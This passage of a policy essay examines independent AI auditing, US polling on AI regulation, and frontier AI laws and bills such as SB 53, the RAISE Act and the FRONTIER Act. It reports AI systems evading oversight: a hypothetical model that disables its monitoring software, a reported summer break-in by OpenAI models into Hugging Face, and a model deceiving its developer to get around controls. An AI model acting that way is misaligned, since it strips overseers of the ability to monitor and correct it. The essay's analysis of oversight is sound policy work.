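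The closest American proposal to the Gujarat reform appeared the day before the accord. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee AI auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would still fund the system through fees, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

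| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The pollution board, rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | A second team, for 20% of readings |
| New York City | The employer | The employer | A city agency, mostly after complaints |
| EU platforms | The platform | The platform | The European Commission can investigate |
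| September 2026 accord | The developer | The developer | The accord names no outside body |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies, through fees | The clearinghouse |

Garcia and Siegel Singh chose private auditors under public oversight partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. But a president who could pressure a testing agency could also pressure their clearinghouse, which assigns the auditors, perhaps to protect a favoured company or punish a critic.

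The optional fees are a bigger weakness if they make the audits optional too. In Gujarat, where the law required an audit, about 30% of the factories in the study failed to submit one in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty factories. A voluntary clearinghouse could similarly attract careful developers and miss those that most need checking.

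Under accreditation, an official body would assess whether an audit firm is competent. Gujarat's experience suggests this would not be enough. The state already certified its auditors and required each team to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. Many auditors reported false figures anyway, because they still had a reason to please the client.

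Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, the industry's broad term for audits and similar checks. The interviewees generally supported accreditation or certification but disagreed about who should provide it. The study concludes that neither is "a silver bullet". It also reserves the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess, so the auditors hired under the accord would be second parties by that definition.

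In September 2025 the British government judged the AI audit market too immature for accreditation. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that audit services vary widely and that technical standards are still developing. The government plans to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, and to certify individual professionals later. Critics in Washington want faster progress, but official approval would mean little if experts had not agreed on what a good audit involves.

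Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier because it needs no new agency. Desai wants assessors to declare relevant business relationships before they start and to document how they manage any conflict. That would help a customer or insurer decide how much to trust a report. But disclosure leaves the incentive in place, and in Gujarat the false reports continued even though the factories openly paid the auditors.

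American law goes further for company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit, and it created a board to oversee auditors. A similar ban for AI would stop a consulting firm from building a developer's controls and then auditing them. It would also reduce the number of available auditors. One auditor who worked under New York's law said that helping clients manage their data had improved the audit, so a strict separation might make audits somewhat worse.

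Rotation, which forces a company to change auditors after a set period, has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors still filed false reports, because a firm known for leniency could expect other factories to hire it. In 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, supported compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. With each change, an AI developer would also lose an auditor that had spent months learning its systems.

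Duflo and colleagues' results suggest checking auditors' work as well as their qualifications. The independent quality review that Desai proposes could do this if the reviewers repeated some of the tests. If they only read the paperwork, they could easily miss an invented result.

### Who profits, and who might be misled

Audit firms would profit from almost any of these rules. The British government estimates that AI assurance contributed about £1 billion to the UK economy in 2024 and could contribute over £18.8 billion by 2035. When New York City consulted on its law, audit firms supported the requirement for independent auditors. Several auditors later told Groves and colleagues that they also sold clients broader advice on responsible AI, and two said the advice paid better than the audits.

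The firms benefit from laws that require many audits, whether or not those audits are strict, though this financial interest does not make them wrong. Desai's proposed standards for qualifications, methods, conflicts of interest and quality control would impose real discipline on the profession. But they would still let developers choose their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Some of the strongest supporters of independent testing worry that weak audits could do harm by giving companies unearned credibility, which researchers call "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. One auditor gave passes even where it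 lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

Readers could make a similar mistake about an audit under the accord. A hospital or bank might take a clean report on a developer's monitoring as proof of safety and skip its own tests. Desai warns that customers may treat narrow findings as a wider endorsement, and wants reports to state clearly what the auditor did not examine.

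Imperfect audits may be worth starting with, but they do not necessarily improve with practice. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed about Local Law 144 compared it to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made or "none of the other pancakes would be better". The audits published under the law gave researchers evidence about hiring tools that they could not have obtained otherwise. But Gujarat's audit system had been running for 13 years when the experiment began, and the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that its information was unreliable.

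Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require companies to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on a public website, including the old ones. In New York, some companies had replaced an earlier audit with a new one at the same web address. A permanent archive would let outsiders compare results over time and notice which auditors never give a company a failing result.

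## What opinion polls show about public support for binding rules

Compulsory audits would need new laws, and several groups that campaign for such laws have paid for polls about them. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that AI companies should follow safety rules and let outsiders test their models. The size of the majority depends heavily on the question, and some popular positions are compatible with the voluntary accord of September 2026.

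### Gallup's 2025 survey

Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to promote American leadership in technology. Gallup did the interviews between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*.

Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted development to be as fast as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure.

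The word "maintain" suggests that suitable rules already exist, but Gallup did not name any. The 80% could include people who were thinking only of data privacy, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a new law on audits.

Gallup also asked who should write the rules, and 54% chose the US government. Another option, having companies work together on a shared set, drew 53%, so some people must have picked both. Only 16% would let each company write its own. The accord's six signatories agreed to draw up shared standards, which is roughly what the 53% asked for. Critics can't fairly cite this survey as evidence that the public rejects industry self-regulation.

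Support for outside testing was stronger, with 72% saying independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who said the government should and 37% who said each company should. The question did not specify who would choose and pay the experts, although the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that this can determine whether testers report honestly.

### Standards, testing and trust in 2026

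Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents favoured requiring companies to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were against. The university runs the poll itself and interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, just before the accord, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The question is much closer to the critics' demands than Gallup's, and is better evidence of support for binding rules, because it is about a requirement on companies.

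Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults that the survey firm funded and conducted on 18 and 19 June. In the poll, 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems reviewed by independent evaluators before deployment, and 89% supported requiring them to publish safety-test results. The share who would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk was 80%.

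The results on review and disclosure list only supporters and opponents. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies, but 35% said they were not sure. The 89% figures therefore probably include many people without a firm opinion.

Polls show low public trust in both AI companies and the government's ability to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a February survey had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The low confidence in government is awkward for critics who want it to set the standards.

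Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency and 21% chose AI companies.

### Polls paid for by campaigners

Campaigners' polls deserve more suspicion, because a sponsor can choose favourable wording and publish only the results it likes. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory standards beat every alternative offered (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Demand Progress, which signed the September letter to the Senate, surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 with a question that contrasted required national standards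 with letting companies decide for themselves (Demand Progress, 2025).

The table compares these results with the most comparable ones from pollsters that do not campaign on AI. It includes a summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

| Subject | Pollster that does not campaign on AI | Campaigning or partisan sponsor |
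|---|---|---|
| More regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 68% say government has done too little | Navigator Research: 66% want more |
| Required safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll: 86% for, 9% against | Demand Progress: 78% for, 6% prefer that companies decide |
| Required review of models | Verasight: 89% for, 11% against | AI Policy Institute: 65% for, 22% prefer voluntary review |
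| Halting development | Quinnipiac University Poll: 30% would stop until safety can be evaluated | Future of Life Institute: just under two-thirds back a pause until safety is proven |

On the first three subjects, the campaigners' figures are no higher than those from the other polls. One reason is that Demand Progress and the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between two policies, which is harder than approving of one.

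Some poll questions favored one answer. In one AI Policy Institute question, the option of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option of no regulation put all responsibility on users. Respondents chose standards by 78% to 8%, as expected from that wording. The 65% to 22% preference for required over voluntary review is more informative because both options included some checking.

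When Demand Progress asked Democrats whether their leaders should support a bill to stop states regulating AI, it first told them that the bill was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress." The answers are therefore a poor measure of what Democrats think of the policy itself.

The gap is largest on halting development. Quinnipiac also let respondents choose to slow development, and 47% did. People who are worried about AI but don't want to stop it may back a pause if a pollster offers them no milder option.

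### Rules that come at a cost

Gallup and Quinnipiac both told respondents that safety might slow AI down, and at least 80% still chose safety. Many people would not see a slowdown as a drawback. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was moving too quickly and only 8% too slowly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, funded the survey of 2,140 adults, which their joint polling centre conducted on 24–28 September (AP-NORC, 2026).

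Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback, and poll results on it depend heavily on question wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

In March 2026, pollster Scott Rasmussen asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict government regulations that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the greater risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were not sure (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

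Fox and Rasmussen both mentioned China, but Fox offered caution, which few people oppose, while Rasmussen offered "strict government regulations". Support for the safer choice was about 80% in the Fox poll and 43% in the Rasmussen poll, though part of the difference may reflect the unsure option. A Politico poll in September also found the public divided. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

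About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). However, AP-NORC asked people to rate these goals, not choose between them, so the results don't show which goal people would give up if two conflicted.

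None of these questions includes a financial cost to the respondent. Support might well be lower if testing added $5 a month to a chatbot subscription or led a company to end its free version, and legislators can't learn how much lower from a poll about slower development.

### Differences between the parties

Most polls find that majorities in both parties support regulating AI, with Democrats more supportive. In a Vanderbilt University poll, however, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to favour regulation, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

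The next table adds an AI Policy Institute poll result from the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* and a Reuters/Ipsos poll result from *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

| Poll and opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025: keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute: create a formal government review before wide release | 76% | 64% |
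| Navigator Research, October 2026: want more regulation | 74% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026: favour stricter regulation | 80% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026: government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026: government is not doing enough | 88% | 59% |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026: favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% |

The partisan gap is widest, at 22 and 29 points, on whether the government has done enough. Many Republicans may hear this as a question about President Trump. Pew's results fit that explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

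Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% chose Republicans. In the AP-NORC survey, taken at about the same time, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job. Much of the difference is probably because Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, though the polls also covered slightly different groups.

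### Opinion before and after the 2026 incidents

The public favoured more regulation before it learned of the summer's break-ins. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Quinnipiac found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

The Annenberg survey has the best design for measuring change because it interviewed 1,241 people twice, in early 2026 and again that summer. The share of all respondents who thought government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which could have been chance. Opposition to new local data centres rose much more in the same survey, from 49% to 61%. But interviewing ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the survey provides little evidence about the effect of the incidents.

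Later polls suggest that people paid more attention to AI but did not broadly change their minds about it. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of people said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September. Support for more regulation in Navigator's polls rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Over the same period, the share naming AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled from 7% to 21%. Most of that rise came after August, when the figure was 11%.

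The incidents are a plausible cause, but Amodei's call for a slowdown, the accord and a midterm campaign full of arguments about data centres came in the same few months. Pollsters cannot separate their effects without asking people why they changed their minds.

The accord does not appear to have settled public worries. Reuters/Ipsos polled registered voters for six days, from the day after the signing to 5 October. In that poll, 57% said the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes Reuters as reporting that most voters also wanted the government to write new regulations.

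Congress can still disappoint voters who want stricter AI rules without serious electoral consequences. Quinnipiac found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but that preference does not necessarily decide how they vote. In Navigator's October poll, 61% put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, nearly three times as many as chose AI.

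### What the public can and cannot judge

These surveys are good evidence that most Americans want required safety standards and outside testing, and that few trust AI companies' leaders. Legislators can reasonably give that weight. But respondents cannot know how often an auditor would catch a dangerous failure, so their support is not evidence that testing would reduce harm. New York's law on hiring tools might have polled very well, but employers could avoid or hide the audits it required.

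Many respondents also say they know little about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about it, and 46% said they did not know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests.

In summer 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025) showed 1,202 adults the case for and against each of several proposals before asking what they thought. According to the University of Maryland, where the programme is based, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. This is evidence that public support holds up when people consider the arguments on both sides, though the researchers chose which arguments people saw.

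The programme ran similar surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts in 2026. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities in both parties support a federal AI agency and required tests for AI programs that make critical decisions. Such tests could cover the hiring and lending tools that concern civil-rights groups. Polls about human extinction or rogue models do not address these tools.

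The polls only partly support the critics on the states' role. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead in regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were unsure. That preference is compatible with the Senate letter's federal floor, since Washington could lead without overriding stricter state laws. The AI Policy Institute found that overriding state laws was the least popular of the proposals it tested, but the institute opposes weak regulation, so the finding would be more convincing if a neutral pollster got the same result.

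## How the demands compare with disclosure laws and bills

Some of the binding rules that people tell pollsters they want already exist. California's SB 53 and the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models are in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two state laws are disclosure laws with one enforceable safeguard, which is that each large developer must follow the safety framework it has published. The developer writes the framework, and neither state requires an outsider to check it.

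### Safety frameworks with legal force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

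A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, the security of its model weights and its use of outside assessors. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside assessors were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The developer must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

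All this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover a chatbot that endangers one teenager or steers Black homebuyers to poorer neighbourhoods.

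SB 53 makes promises much easier to enforce than deception law does. California's attorney general has to show only that a large developer failed to follow its own framework, not that the broken promise was likely to mislead customers. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented the change.

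New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. But it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

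The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Every developer must keep technical documents and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

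The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the law's requirements by other means. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter calls for independent outside evaluation, except where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

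The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes | No |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | General-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶; duties grow with revenue and spending |
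| What the developer must publish | Framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | Training-data summary; under the Code, safety summaries where necessary | Framework, model reports and redacted audits |
| Who checks it | No required outside check | No required outside check | The Commission can; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly auditor; a licensed verifier for the biggest developers |
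| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general, with the Department of Financial Services | European Commission | US attorney general and participating state ones |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
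| Can injured people sue under it? | No, though staff can sue over retaliation | No | No claim for damages | Not the developer; a verifier only for wilful misconduct |

The state penalties are small compared with the cost of delay. In the earlier hypothetical example, a $1 million fine would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of skipping the tests, while a $300 million fine would be needed to make skipping cost as much as testing. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion about that much, and the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach that amount after 300 days.

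People harmed by a model can still sue under older laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve existing legal rights, so a victim could claim negligence and cite the company's violation of its own framework as evidence. In Europe, a revised product-liability directive that explicitly covers software applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under either route, victims would usually still have difficulty proving what went wrong inside the company.

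### Compulsory audits in Illinois, optional ones in California

Illinois became the first state to make audits compulsory when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audits do not begin until 2028. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

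The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. That would stop developers from withholding unfavorable audits, as some employers apparently did under New York City's law on hiring tools. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

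California took a more cautious approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the first requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the findings. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

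SB 813 explicitly makes it optional for developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. An audit gives the developer no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the jury a clean report, and the victim could reply that the auditor never examined the feature that caused the harm. Early versions of the bill would have given certified developers a stronger defence, which would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to them.

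Newsom also asked four experts for advice on going further: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). They were to consider whether developers should have to embed evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

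The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They go well beyond SB 53, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026):

- baseline safety standards and independent oversight for all AI developers
- independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing dangerous models
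- state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency
- state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input

This is close to what the coalition asked the Senate for, but it is not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Lawmakers will have to settle some difficult details. A shutdown order would work on a model that runs on its developer's computers, but the state could not recall one whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. Standards for "all" developers would also apply to small firms that SB 53 deliberately left out.

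### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the *FRONTIER Act* as requiring developers to embed outside evaluators, and reports that OpenAI supports the bill. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a little looser. It requires ongoing assessment and timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, but does not say that evaluators must work inside the company.

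Under the bill, a large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework. A very large one, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's controls were good enough. Auditors under the September 2026 accord are not asked to do this.

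At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate, and the government would receive a summary. This addresses a common criticism of voluntary testing, that the company can ignore a bad result.

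Some of the bill's incentives are well designed. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a proper fix. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and injured people could sue a verifier only by proving wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection is so broad that a careless verifier would face little risk of liability, though verifiers may need some protection because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them.

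The test of adequacy is also vague. A developer passes if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might therefore accept a higher chance of disaster from a model that promised large medical advances, and another might reasonably disagree. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar difficulty with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, arguing that its audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, considers the bill's flexibility an advantage because it keeps Congress from fixing technical standards that would soon go out of date. Flexible standards can keep up with the technology, but until evaluation methods improve, verifiers will make many of the judgements that a fixed standard would otherwise settle.

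The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding by the secretary. Wilfully defying an order could bring ten years in prison. No one in the federal government, including the president, could use any other federal power to restrict a model on these grounds. That addresses the libertarian worry that officials can punish AI companies without clear limits, though a company could not normally challenge a provisional order in court before it became final.

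If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. Very large developers would then have up to a year after the department licensed the first available verifier, so compulsory assessments might not start until the middle of 2028.

Proposals for government review before release go further. On 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, senators reportedly blocked a bill to make such review mandatory. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced a year earlier, would, for example, require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department and bar them from deploying a model without complying. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day.

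In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of a leading AI developer, outlined another law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training, a power that SB 53 does not contain. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the proposal is an essay and not a bill, it leaves open many of the same questions as the coalition's letter.

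### One model release under different rules

Tamarack, a hypothetical American company, plans to release a model worldwide on 1 March 2027. It earns $8 billion a year and used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model. In the company's own tests, the model switched off the software monitoring it in one run out of 200. Tamarack's framework allows up to one in 100, so the model passes.

In California, Tamarack publishes its report on the day of release. The public reads a summary of the tests and learns that the model met the company's limit, though Tamarack may leave out details that could help an attacker. SB 53 does not require an outsider to check the result or give any official the power to stop the release, and Tamarack faces no penalty because it followed its framework.

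New Yorkers read the same report. The state also has a statement naming Tamarack's main owners and emergency contacts. Tamarack must file that statement and pay its share of the office's costs to operate the model lawfully in New York, but the state cannot keep the model out just because one in 200 seems too high.

In the EU, Tamarack must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the computing threshold. If it has signed the Code's safety chapter, it also gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, and outside evaluators will normally have tested the model. The Commission can demand more information, test the model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order it off the European market. But the release needs no advance permission, so it goes ahead unless officials act. Officials know much more than they would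 in California, but the public could know less because it may see only summaries.

The coalition's letter does not describe its preferred system in this much detail, so this example assumes that a federal agency has set a limit of one in 1,000 and that an independent assessor repeats the test before release. The assessor finds a rate close to Tamarack's and publishes it. The model fails here but passes in the other system because a different body set the limit. The agency can hold back the release until the company fixes the problem.

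The delay might prevent a disaster, or it might protect no one if the agency chose its limit badly or the test was so artificial that the model would never behave that way in ordinary use. Under the FRONTIER Act, once its assessments began, an auditor would confirm that Tamarack had followed its own rule, and a verifier would ask whether one in 100 was a sensible rule. The Commerce Secretary could stop the release only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a rate of one in 200 would probably not establish that by itself.

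### The first alleged breaches

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, alleged that the company had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company had not put them in place.

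OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when high cyber ability was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed the model lacked the second ability. The dispute shows that when a company writes the rule a court would enforce, it benefits from ambiguous wording, which makes the rule harder to break and violations harder to prosecute. No penalty was publicly known as of early December 2026.

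The summer's break-ins exposed a different weakness. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in at Hugging Face injured no one and caused far less damage than the law's $1 billion threshold.

A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also trigger the duty, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident began during testing, so lawyers could argue about whether it qualified. The FRONTIER Act removes the requirement of death or injury, so it would cover a loss of control like this one much more clearly. New York's law keeps California's wording, so its shorter deadline does not apply to incidents that fall outside that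 wording.

Even reportable incidents may stay hidden for a long time. California keeps the reports confidential and must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Confidentiality makes sense when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but customers would not learn which products to avoid from a summary that lists four incidents at three unnamed companies.

SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which METR criticised for understating the speed-up in the company's research, could have raised a question under this rule. METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law, and a court would probably need evidence of more than poor emphasis. The attorney general would also need to learn what the report's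 private version said, which METR knew only because Anthropic had shared it.

### Protection for people who speak up

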